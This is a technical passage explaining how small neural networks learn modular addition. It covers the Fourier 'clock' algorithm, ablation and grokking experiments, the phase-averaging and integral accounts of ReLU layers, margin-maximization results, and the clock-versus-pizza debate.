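| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1.

The need for several frequencies is much greater modulo 113. With any single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and two wrong answers score 0.9985, a lead of about 0.0015. The network could multiply the scores by several thousand to widen this gap, but that would take large weights, which weight decay penalises. For frequency 14, the two highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right answer. They score −0.99 on frequency 35, which rules them out. Answers 16 away score well on both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96) but score −0.65 on frequency 52. With equal weights on all five key frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

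### Testing the algorithm on the trained network

Nanda and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, the output weights of all 512 neurons should be combinations of ten functions of c, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. An approximation built from those ten functions differs from the actual weights by less than 0.55% of their overall size.

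Each of the ten functions of c has its own weighted sum of neuron activations, which should be proportional to cos ω(a + b) or sin ω(a + b). For the cosine at frequency 14, the measured sum was mostly 44.6 cos ωa · cos ωb − 43.6 sin ωa · sin ωb. The two coefficients are nearly equal and opposite, as the addition formula requires. In each of the ten sums, a single cosine or sine of a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. A formula with only five adjustable numbers, the weights on the five cosines, explained 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million final logits, one for each combination of a, b and c.

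The fit for individual neurons is looser. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with the sines and cosines of a and of b at one frequency, and their products. For 433 of the 512 neurons (85%), this explained more than 85% of the variance. The output weights of these neurons are also concentrated on the same frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group affect the logits almost only through the cosine and sine of that frequency. Another group of neurons, whose function nobody has explained, has no particular frequency and is active for every input, so ReLU leaves their values unchanged.

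A good fit can still miss what matters for the answer, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted functions | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the activations that are cosines or sines of ω(a + b) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
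| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The paper emphasizes that some of these changes improve the network, in one case by 77%. These improvements are small in absolute terms, since in each of the first five rows the network gives the right answer a probability above 99.9999%, but they do show that the discarded parts were unnecessary. In the last row, the network without the ten directions does worse than guessing all 113 answers with equal probability, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also increased the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not.

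### Watching the algorithm form

Nanda and colleagues then applied the same intervention to copies of the network saved throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the cosines and sines of ω(a + b) at the key frequencies, so it measures how well the algorithm would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely change the loss of a network that has memorised its examples, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies.

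For roughly the first 1,400 steps, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about step 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was giving the same answers to its training examples while relying increasingly on the key frequencies. Test loss dropped suddenly only after step 9,400. Over the same period, the total size of the weights fell sharply and the remaining weights became more concentrated on a few frequencies, as would be expected if weight decay were removing the memorised solution. The algorithm was therefore largely in place before test performance improved, which counts against the idea that grokking is a random search that eventually finds a general solution.

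Researchers can compute these measures only after training, because they need to know which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues suggest getting around this by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest. They also say they can't predict when the jump will come. Furuta and colleagues later proposed two measures for other operations. One tracks how few frequencies dominate a weight matrix and works well for addition. The other tracks whether cosines or sines dominate and works better for multiplication.

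Experiments give some support to the weight decay explanation. Without weight decay, the network did not grok within the training run and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the general algorithm never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Nanda and colleagues guess that sudden spikes in the loss had a similar effect in runs that grokked without weight decay, such as the best-known one by Power and colleagues.

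The amount of data mattered just as much. The network generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the addition table, but with 20% or less it had still not generalised after 40,000 steps. In a later review of the 2022 post, Nanda calls grokking a fragile state that appears only when the settings are just right, and thinks people overestimate how much it reveals about language models. Nanda also describes the techniques as very specific to modular addition.

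### Other runs, other frequencies

Four more networks, which differed from the first only in their random seed, each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss slightly, as before.

Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. They conclude that every network trained with weight decay that generalised used some variation of the algorithm, though the variations differed considerably. One network, trained on 80% of the table, had two key frequencies, and the sum of cosines explained only 64% of the variance in its logits. In networks trained with dropout, the embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies, although the researchers could still identify five to nine in the output weights.

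Why a network settles on one set of frequencies rather than another was an open question in 2022. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this for two-layer networks as a kind of lottery. The frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on how large each one is at the start and how far its phases are out of line. In the comments on the 2022 post, Nanda cites an observation by Eric Michaud that fits with this. When the untrained embedding is plotted along the two directions in which the trained embedding forms a circle, the points already look somewhat circular. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that the lottery analysis assumes Fourier components are the right units, because it begins by splitting the weights into them. The paper instead tries to derive these units from the training data, also for a two-layer network.

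Later researchers still describe the trained network as having circular embeddings, a small set of frequencies, and clusters of neurons that each follow one frequency. Chughtai and colleagues extended this description to other groups by replacing the sines and cosines with the matrices of irreducible representations.

### Where the multiplication happens

The experiments above show which functions the neurons produce and that the output depends on them. They give much less evidence about how the network multiplies cos ωa by cos ωb, which needs explaining because a ReLU neuron has no operation for multiplying two inputs.

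Attention does have one. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's weight on a is close to 0.5 + p(a) − p(b), where p is a wave of a single frequency. This explained at least 97.9% of the variance for all four heads. If v(a) and v(b) are what the head reads from the two inputs, its output is

½(v(a) + v(b)) + (p(a) − p(b)) · (v(a) − v(b)).

Multiplying out the second term gives products such as p(a)v(b). If p is a cosine and v a sine of the same frequency, the mixed products add up to −sin ω(a + b), exactly the kind of term the algorithm needs. (The terms that involve only a or only b are left over, and something later has to cancel them.)

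Two of the heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two both have frequency 42 but opposite signs, so the weight one puts on a is the weight the other puts on b. Because they also read nearly the same information, their products cancel and their combined output is roughly v(a) + v(b), which contains all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues think these heads just amplify the embedding, which weight decay keeps small.

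If that is right, attention supplies products for only two of the five frequencies, and the products for 14, 41 and 42 must come almost entirely from the ReLU neurons. The paper does not explain how the neurons produce them. Describing a neuron's activation as a combination of products doesn't explain this. Neither do the replacement experiments, because the researchers inserted fitted functions that already contained the products. The online notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* raise this point and ask whether the network really uses the addition formulas. The 2023 abstract describes the algorithm as "fully" reverse engineered, but Nanda acknowledges in a later review that some details remained unclear.

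Later work revised this part of the account. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's algorithm the "Clock" and found it in a similar transformer for addition modulo 59. When they fixed the attention weights so that attention could not multiply, the network learned a different circuit, the "Pizza", from the same circular embeddings. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) criticise the earlier work for treating the ReLU layer as a black box and checking its output on every input. For networks with fixed attention, they explain the layer as a form of numerical integration. The modulo-113 transformer seems to multiply partly in its attention heads and partly in its neurons, so their explanation does not directly apply to it.

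## How a layer of cosine neurons adds two numbers

Networks with one hidden layer learn to add modulo a prime with perfect accuracy, even without attention to multiply cos ωa by cos ωb. The nonlinearity of the activation function produces these products instead. It also produces many unwanted terms, most of which cancel when the network sums the outputs of its neurons. The algebra is easiest to follow with x² as the activation instead of ReLU.

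### One neuron with a squared activation

Let ω = 2πk/n for some frequency k, and take a neuron with

L(a) = cos(ωa + φ), R(b) = cos(ωb + φ), U(c) = cos(ωc + 2φ).

The phase φ determines where the neuron's wave starts and varies from neuron to neuron. The output phase is always twice the input phase. Squaring the pre-activation gives

(L(a) + R(b))² = 1 + ½cos(2ωa + 2φ) + ½cos(2ωb + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ) + cos ω(a − b).

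The fourth term contains the sum a + b, and the other four are by-products. The neuron multiplies all five by U(c) before adding them to the logit of c. A product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum, so the fourth term becomes

½cos ω(a + b − c) + ½cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ).

The first half no longer depends on the phase φ, so every neuron of this frequency contributes the same wave, which peaks at c = a + b. The second half still depends on φ and therefore differs between neurons.

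### What survives the averaging

If many neurons share the frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, any wave that still contains φ averages to zero across those neurons.

| Term of the square | Average after multiplying by U(c) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| ½cos(2ωa + 2φ) | ¼cos ω(2a − c) |
| ½cos(2ωb + 2φ) | ¼cos ω(2b − c) |
| cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ) | ½cos ω(a + b − c) |
| cos ω(a − b) | 0 |

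The three surviving waves add up to

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · cos ω(a + b − c).

The cancellation only requires the sines and cosines of 2φ and of 4φ to average to zero across the neurons, so the phases don't have to be spread perfectly evenly. Three neurons with phases 120 degrees apart meet this condition, but four neurons 90 degrees apart don't, because their values of 4φ differ by whole turns.

For a single frequency, the right answer always scores at least as high as any other, but the squared factor shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the factor is 1 for 7 + 7, 0.25 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 10 + 4. In the last case all twelve answers get the same score, so this frequency doesn't help identify the right one.

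Other frequencies fill such gaps, at a price. For an odd prime p, the cosines cos(2πkm/p) for k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 add up to (p − 1)/2 if m is a multiple of p, and to −½ otherwise. If every frequency has equal weight and a and b are different, the totals are therefore:

| Candidate answer | Score | Score for 9 + 5 modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| c = a + b | p/4 − ½ | 5.25 (answer 14) |
| c = 2a or c = 2b | p/8 − ½ | 2.375 (answers 18 and 10) |
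| any other c | −½ | −0.5 |

The network's output also has false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true peak at a + b when measured from the floor of −½. If a = b, all three peaks coincide. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang, Chen and Yang) derives this result and calls the output a "flawed indicator function". The false peaks don't reduce accuracy, because the true peak is always higher by at least p/8, and larger weights can increase that gap until the network reaches any desired confidence.

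When the modulus is even, the false peaks cause errors whenever the two inputs are half the modulus apart. For example, on the 12-hour clock, a = 10 and b = 4 add to 2, but 2a and 2b both equal 8. The two false peaks therefore fall on the same answer, and together they are as high as the true peak.

### Separate phases for the two inputs

The false peaks arise because L and R have the same phase. He, Wang, Chen and Yang's network forces this, since it uses one set of input weights for both a and b. A network with separate weights can give each input its own phase:

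L(a) = cos(ωa + φ), R(b) = cos(ωb + χ), U(c) = cos(ωc + φ + χ).

The term that produced the false peak at 2a is now ¼cos(ω(2a − c) + φ − χ). It still contains phases, so it cancels across neurons if φ and χ are spread independently, and so does the corresponding term for 2b. Only ½cos ω(a + b − c) remains. The factor that depended on a − b also disappears, because different neurons are now inactive for different pairs of inputs. Removing that factor removes the tie for even moduli.

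*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives these weights as an explicit solution, with random phases for the two inputs. With random phases, the unwanted terms cancel only approximately, so accuracy depends on the number of neurons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) repeats the derivation and adds that, with suitable scaling, the output of a wide network approaches 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. Gromov compared the explicit weights with a trained network for addition modulo 97. In both, the logit of answer 6 responds mainly to inputs that add up to 6. In the explicit solution, it also responds weakly where 2a = 6, 2b = 6 or a − b = 6, but these responses are not visible in the trained network. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons, because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better.

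The same construction works for a² + b², or any other sum of a function of a and a function of b, if the waves take those functions as inputs instead of a and b. Gromov found no such formula for multiplication. But for nonzero numbers, the logarithmic order described earlier turns multiplication modulo p into addition modulo p − 1, so the same weights work with log a and log b as the inputs. Since p − 1 is even, this requires separate phases. The approach also extends to longer sums. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), a network with 5,000 hidden neurons learned to add four numbers modulo 11 from half of all possible examples, and its weights became periodic like those of an explicit solution.

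### Replacing the square with ReLU

Going back to shared phases, the pre-activation is

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).

This contains only half of the angle ω(a + b) that the network needs. ReLU can double the angle, because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 and taking the absolute value of a cosine folds its negative half upwards. The folded wave repeats twice as often:

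|cos θ| = 2/π + (4/3π)cos 2θ − (4/15π)cos 4θ + …

With its phase of 2φ, the output weight U(c) picks out the cos 2θ part, and averaging over φ removes everything else. The result is

(2/3π) · |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos ω(a + b − c).

The x/2 part contributes nothing. Shifting φ by half a turn reverses the sign of the pre-activation but leaves U(c) unchanged, so the x/2 parts of neurons half a turn apart cancel.

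The result differs from that of the squared activation only by an overall constant and in the factor in a − b, which is now an absolute value instead of a square. If we expand this factor in the same way as |cos θ| and sum over the frequencies, the false peaks at 2a and 2b fall from a half to about a third of the height of the true peak.

An experiment in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* supports this picture. The paper trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, then swapped in other activation functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and x⁸, but fell close to chance with x (4.1%) and x³ (3.6%). Functions like x and x³ change sign with their input, so the contributions of neurons half a turn apart cancel completely.

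With separate, evenly spread phases, the argument works for ReLU too. The average over both phases can depend only on ω(a + b − c), and equals (4/3π²)cos ω(a + b − c), with no false peaks. This is exact only for infinitely many neurons, because ReLU produces infinitely many higher multiples of the frequency and a finite set of phases cannot cancel them all. This fits with Gromov's finding that the explicit weights also work with ReLU but need a wider network to reach 100% accuracy. Gromov had only experimental evidence for this.

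### Neurons as sample points of an integral

An average over all phases is an integral, but a real network has a finite number of neurons, with phases set by training. Yip and colleagues interpret the neurons as sample points for estimating the integral. They studied transformers that add modulo 59 with attention fixed at ½ for both inputs, so L and R are the same function. Their main network has 512 neurons and four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). In most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. For frequency 12, the output phases are very close to twice the input phases.

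The identity behind their account is

∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos ω(a + b − c),

with φ running over a full turn. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve being integrated. Its phase determines where on the curve the rectangle gets its height, and the size of its weights determines the width. Adding up the neurons adds up the rectangles. Earlier researchers had observed that the ReLU layer doubles the angle, and the integral explains why.

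Yip and colleagues also wanted to check the explanation without running every input. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can get from the top of each rectangle. They add up these limits, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly doubled, to bound the error for all inputs. The time needed to compute this bound grows only with the number of weights.

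| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error over all inputs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved upper bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

These errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 would be no better than assuming that the integral is always zero. All four bounds are below 1, but they cover only the |x|/2 part of ReLU. The linear part can be tabulated exactly, with one column for each input. For ReLU as a whole, the best absolute bound at frequency 12 is 0.55, which is worthless because the average integral is 0.42. The other three bounds are between 0.34 and 0.40, only just below the average.

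The network is also much more accurate than the proof guarantees. Yip and colleagues explain that the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and that neighbouring errors partly cancel, but they don't know an efficient way to account for this. The spacing of the phases shows how much the cancellation matters. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, which implies roughly 116 neurons. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049, about as large as random placement would give. With equal weights, this many random phases would typically produce an error of around 0.3, not 0.05. The network's phases and weights must therefore balance each other much better than they would by chance, and the integral account doesn't explain how they come to do so.

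The pattern was common but not universal in other networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron not dominated by a constant had the same main frequency for its input and output. In 78 of those 100, the output phases closely followed twice the input phases at every key frequency. Only 54 passed the test for evenly spread phases, which required the average gap to exceed the standard deviation of the gaps. This test is weak because the two are about equal for random phases. Even so, the errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies in the 100 networks.

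### A second wave that reduces the false peaks

The integral predicts that each cosine in the logits is multiplied by |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|. In the main network, cosines with this factor explained 86% of the variance in the logits, while plain cosines of ω(a + b − c) explained 98%. When Yip and colleagues isolated the |x|/2 part of ReLU, the formula with the factor explained 99% and the one without it explained 85%. So the absolute value behaves as the integral predicts, and the linear part of ReLU adds something that makes the size of the logits depend less on a − b.

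Yip and colleagues traced this to a small second wave in the input weights. Across the seeds, about 84% of neurons had their second-largest component at twice the main frequency, usually with a phase close to 2φ plus half a turn. L(a) therefore contains a term −β cos(2ωa + 2φ), where β is a small positive number, and R(b) contains the same term for b. Shifting φ by half a turn leaves these terms unchanged, so they survive in the linear part of ReLU. Multiplying by U(c) and averaging gives

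−(β/4) · (cos ω(2a − c) + cos ω(2b − c)).

These waves are the ones that produce the false peaks, but with the opposite sign. Yip and colleagues describe the effect in terms of a − b. The sum in brackets equals 2cos ω(a − b) · cos ω(a + b − c), so the correction supports the right answer when a and b are about half a turn apart, where the main wave is weakest. The false peaks and the weak spots are the same defect described in two ways, and the second wave reduces both.

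### Why a large margin favours single frequencies

An explicit solution shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Gromov found similar weights in networks with a squared activation trained by plain gradient descent, with no weight decay or other regularisation. The output phase was usually close to the sum of the two input phases, and more so with the AdamW optimiser. The weights were not perfectly periodic even at the end of training.

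Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which weights are best by a particular standard. For one pair of inputs, the margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong logit. A network's margin is the smallest of these over the whole table. Since larger weights would increase it, the total size of the weights is held fixed. Morwani and colleagues proved that every network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

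- In each neuron, L, R and U are cosines of equal height and the same frequency, and the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The first property matches Gromov's explicit weights. It holds because a neuron's average contribution to the margin is larger when its weights are concentrated on one frequency. Each frequency contributes the product of the neuron's strengths in L, R and U, and these products are added together, while the limit on weight size applies to the squares of the strengths. If L, R and U each have strength 1 at a single frequency, the product is 1. If the neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 1/√2, and the two products add up to only 0.71.

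The theorem requires a squared activation, no biases, a prime modulus greater than 2, the complete addition table and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is eight per frequency. Its measure of weight size is the sum of the cubed lengths of each neuron's list of weights, whereas ordinary weight decay uses the sum of squares. The theorem is relevant to training because, as the penalty on weight size shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest possible penalised loss approach the largest margin. Gradient descent might not find those networks, although it came close in experiments that matched the theorem's assumptions.

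Typical ReLU networks don't meet several of these assumptions and match the conclusions only in part. Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network modulo 71 with the ordinary penalty. The strongest frequency in a neuron's input weights had about 90% of the power, compared with almost 100% in the network that fitted the theorem. Most of the 151 transformers that Yip and colleagues trained had only three to five key frequencies out of 29, so the second property fails for them. The theorem also has a version for groups whose irreps are all real.

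### How one frequency wins inside a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* follows the weights during training instead of comparing finished networks. Its ReLU network trained modulo 23 developed the conditions that the averaging argument needs. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, the phases were spread roughly evenly within each frequency, and the waves had similar heights.

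To explain them, the team analysed a network with a squared activation and very small starting weights, trained on the complete addition table. At first the logits are close to zero, so the network gives all answers almost equal probability. Reducing the ordinary loss then amounts to increasing the average gap between the correct answer's logit and the others, which connects this analysis to the margin theorem. At this stage the neurons barely affect one another, and each frequency inside a neuron grows independently.

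Let α and β now be the heights of one frequency's wave in a neuron's input and output weights, and let D be twice the input phase minus the output phase. The heights grow at the rates

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D.

A wave that is twice as high in both layers grows four times as fast, so a small early lead quickly becomes a large one. Growth is fastest when the two phases are aligned (D is zero), and the wave shrinks if D is more than a quarter turn. Training also rotates the phases towards alignment. The frequency that starts with high waves and good alignment therefore tends to outgrow the others in its neuron.

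The formal results are narrower than this description. One theorem shows that a neuron that starts with a single frequency keeps it during the early stage of training. The result on competition allows a neuron to start with many frequencies but gives them all the same height, so only alignment can decide which one wins. In their later work on general groups, He and colleagues allow separate input weights and random starting heights. For commutative groups, they prove that the frequency dominant at the start wins almost surely, that each frequency is equally likely to win, and that the phases end up evenly distributed. These proofs still assume the squared activation and the complete table.

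Ordinary experiments meet neither condition. When the team trained a network on 75% of the table modulo 23, its neurons had begun to favour single frequencies by the time it memorised its examples, but they still contained noise at other frequencies. Weight decay later removed most of this noise. Test accuracy was already about 70% at the point of memorisation, but only because the network treats a and b alike, so it gets (b, a) right whenever it has memorised (a, b). It failed on every pair it had not seen in either order.

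The squared activation is also a poor choice in practice, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow so quickly that they dominate the output. ReLU trains more reliably, but it preserves a single frequency only approximately. In the team's experiment, neurons that started with frequency k also acquired weak waves at 3k and 5k in their input weights, and at 2k and 3k in their output weights. The accompanying proposition reverses this pattern, with only odd multiples in the output weights. A direct calculation supports the experiment. Early in training, the push on the output weights is proportional to |cos(ωc/2 + φ)|, apart from a constant, and this contains both even and odd multiples of the frequency. The push on the input weights contains only odd ones. The wave at 2k that Yip and colleagues found in the input weights therefore probably appears later in training, once the neurons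 start to affect one another.

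## Two circuits for modular addition, and the claim that they are one algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found two circuits, the clock and the pizza, in transformers that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. The clock network has trainable attention, and the pizza network has fixed attention that weights a and b equally. Both reach 100% accuracy. Both also embed the numbers on circles, one for each frequency k the network uses, and place a at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/59. According to Zhong and colleagues, the networks then combine the points for a and b in different ways.

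### Adding angles or averaging points

The clock, which is Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, produces the point at angle ω(a + b). The pizza averages the two points instead. The average has the coordinates

cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2) and cos(ω(a − b)/2) · sin(ω(a + b)/2).

It lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on a + b, and its distance from the centre is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, all pairs that add up to 2 have their average on the line through 1 and 7 o'clock:

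| Pair | 1 + 1 | 0 + 2 | 11 + 3 | 10 + 4 | 9 + 5 | 8 + 6 | 7 + 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Direction | 1 o'clock | 1 o'clock | 1 o'clock | none | 7 o'clock | 7 o'clock | 7 o'clock |

Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name "pizza". The average of 10 and 4 is the centre, where all the slices meet, so it gives no information about the answer. Modulo an odd number like 59, no two inputs are exactly opposite, but the average of two nearly opposite inputs is close to the centre, where small errors matter more.

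The network still has to double the angle of the line and give the same output for both halves of it. It can do both with absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t. Trained networks use more neurons and get a closer approximation. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues isolated 44 neurons tied to a single frequency and found that their combined output closely followed 8cos(2t + 2).

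For each frequency, the two circuits give answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos ω(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos ω(a + b − c)

The pizza formula is the same as the formula for a layer of ReLU cosine neurons with shared phases, so averaging points on a circle and averaging over neuron phases are two descriptions of the same circuit.

### Telling the circuits apart

When c is the right answer, the clock formula gives the same score for every pair, while the pizza formula gives a lower score the further apart a and b are on the circle. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. They took the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged it over all values of a − b, and divided it by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means the logit varies mainly with a − b, as the pizza formula predicts.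 In a perfect clock the logit would not vary, so the ratio would be undefined. A high value therefore reflects variation that neither formula predicts.

Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. If a network's output depends only on the sum of the embeddings, the two gradients are identical and the measure is 1. In a perfect clock with one frequency, the similarity is cos ω(a − b), which averages to 0 over all pairs.

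| Measure | Fixed attention | Trainable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with only three circles of the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

These values clearly separate the two networks, but 0.33 is well above 0, so the network with trainable attention was not a pure clock even by this measure.

Zhong and colleagues then kept only one circle of the embedding at a time. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected if averages near the centre cause the errors. The other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits and the clock formula explained 75%. This gap is about as large as it could be. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of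 the variance in artificial logits generated from the other, so a good fit to one formula can't rule out the other.

Keeping one circle also removes a correction. In the fixed-attention network, each of the three main circles had a companion with twice the frequency. The average of the two points on the companion circle contributes

−cos ω(a − b) · cos ω(a + b − c),

which supports the right answer when a and b are far apart. Zhong and colleagues call this an accompanying pizza and found that it mattered more early in training than at the end. It has the same form as the correction that Yip and colleagues later traced to a second wave in the input weights, which made the logits of their fixed-attention network look more like a clock's than a pizza's.

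### Attention strength and mixed networks

To find out what determines which circuit a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with an adjustable "attention rate", which blends fixed attention (rate 0) with ordinary attention (rate 1). At a width of 128, the learned circuit shifted from pizza to clock as the rate increased. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width benefits the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number.

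Networks with full attention don't always learn a clock, though. After several attempts at width 1,024, Zhong and colleagues found one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which is a pizza by both measures. In another run with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

Many networks fell between the two types. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some of these are hybrids that use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. That would explain the intermediate values, but so would circles that each behave partly like a clock and partly like a pizza.

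They also left most of the networks they trained out of their main comparison. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings close enough to perfect waves to count as circular, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Others had embeddings that looked like lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues later reproduced such curves by plotting two principal components that had different frequencies. This explains the curves but not why the networks were excluded, because the criterion for circularity is applied to each component separately. A component that mixes several frequencies would fail it, even if every neuron were a clean cosine.

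### From remainders to approximate cosets

The pizza circuit posed a problem for the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal solutions. If small changes to a toy network produce a different algorithm, explaining one network may reveal little about the next. In response, McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and the pizza implement the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, much as breadth-first search is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a queue or a linked list.

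The actual Chinese remainder theorem concerns a modulus that is a product of numbers with no common factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose that a number c from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number for every pair of remainders, so we can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. For 50 + 51, the remainders modulo 7 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The remainders modulo 13 are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 modulo 13. These are the remainders of c, so 50 + 51 is 10 modulo 91.

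Each list is a coset. For example, modulo 91, the value of a neuron of frequency 7 depends only on the remainder after division by 13. The theorem doesn't apply to a prime modulus, which has no factors other than 1 and itself.

McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate cosets instead. If d is the step between neighbours on a neuron's relabelled circle, an approximate coset around c is a run of elements

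c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d,

where k₁ and k₂ are any whole numbers from 1 to n. On the 12-hour clock, a neuron of frequency 5 has d = 5. With k₁ = k₂ = 2, the approximate coset around 0 is {2, 7, 0, 5, 10}, which are exactly the hours where cos(150x°) is positive.

According to their theorem, a "simple neuron" in the first layer is active only on an approximate coset that contains the right answer. In a simple neuron, L, R and U are cosines of the same frequency, and the output phase is the sum of the input phases. The theorem holds in a weaker sense than its wording suggests. For any fixed b, the values of a that activate the neuron form a run on the relabelled circle, and so do the matching answers a + b. An active neuron can still lower the right answer's score. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1 and all phases zero, the pair (0, 5) has a pre-activation of 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, so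 the neuron is active, but its output weight at the right answer, 5, is −0.87. Neurons in later layers receive combinations of the first-layer activation patterns.

### How many frequencies are enough

The abstract algorithm uses several random frequencies, each with its own group of neurons, and adds up their scores. McCracken and colleagues estimate how many are needed. Suppose that m random frequencies contribute equally, so that answer c scores

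h(c) = Σ cos(2πkᵢ(c − a − b)/n).

The right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n. For n = 113, ln n is about 4.7, so five frequencies are enough, and Nanda and colleagues' main network had five. Their other networks had three or four, which doesn't contradict the bound because it gives a sufficient number, not a minimum.

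The number of frequencies needed grows logarithmically with n because a wrong answer scores highly only if it lies near a peak of almost every wave. Each additional random frequency reduces the chance of this by a roughly constant factor, and there are n − 1 wrong answers to rule out. The published proof is heuristic because it replaces each cosine with a parabola that is accurate only near the peak. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same logarithmic growth rigorously, although with a larger constant.

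To test the prediction, McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention for moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers for moduli up to 4,013. In both cases a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very well. They used lower learning rates and weaker weight decay for larger moduli, so the modulus was not the only thing that changed.

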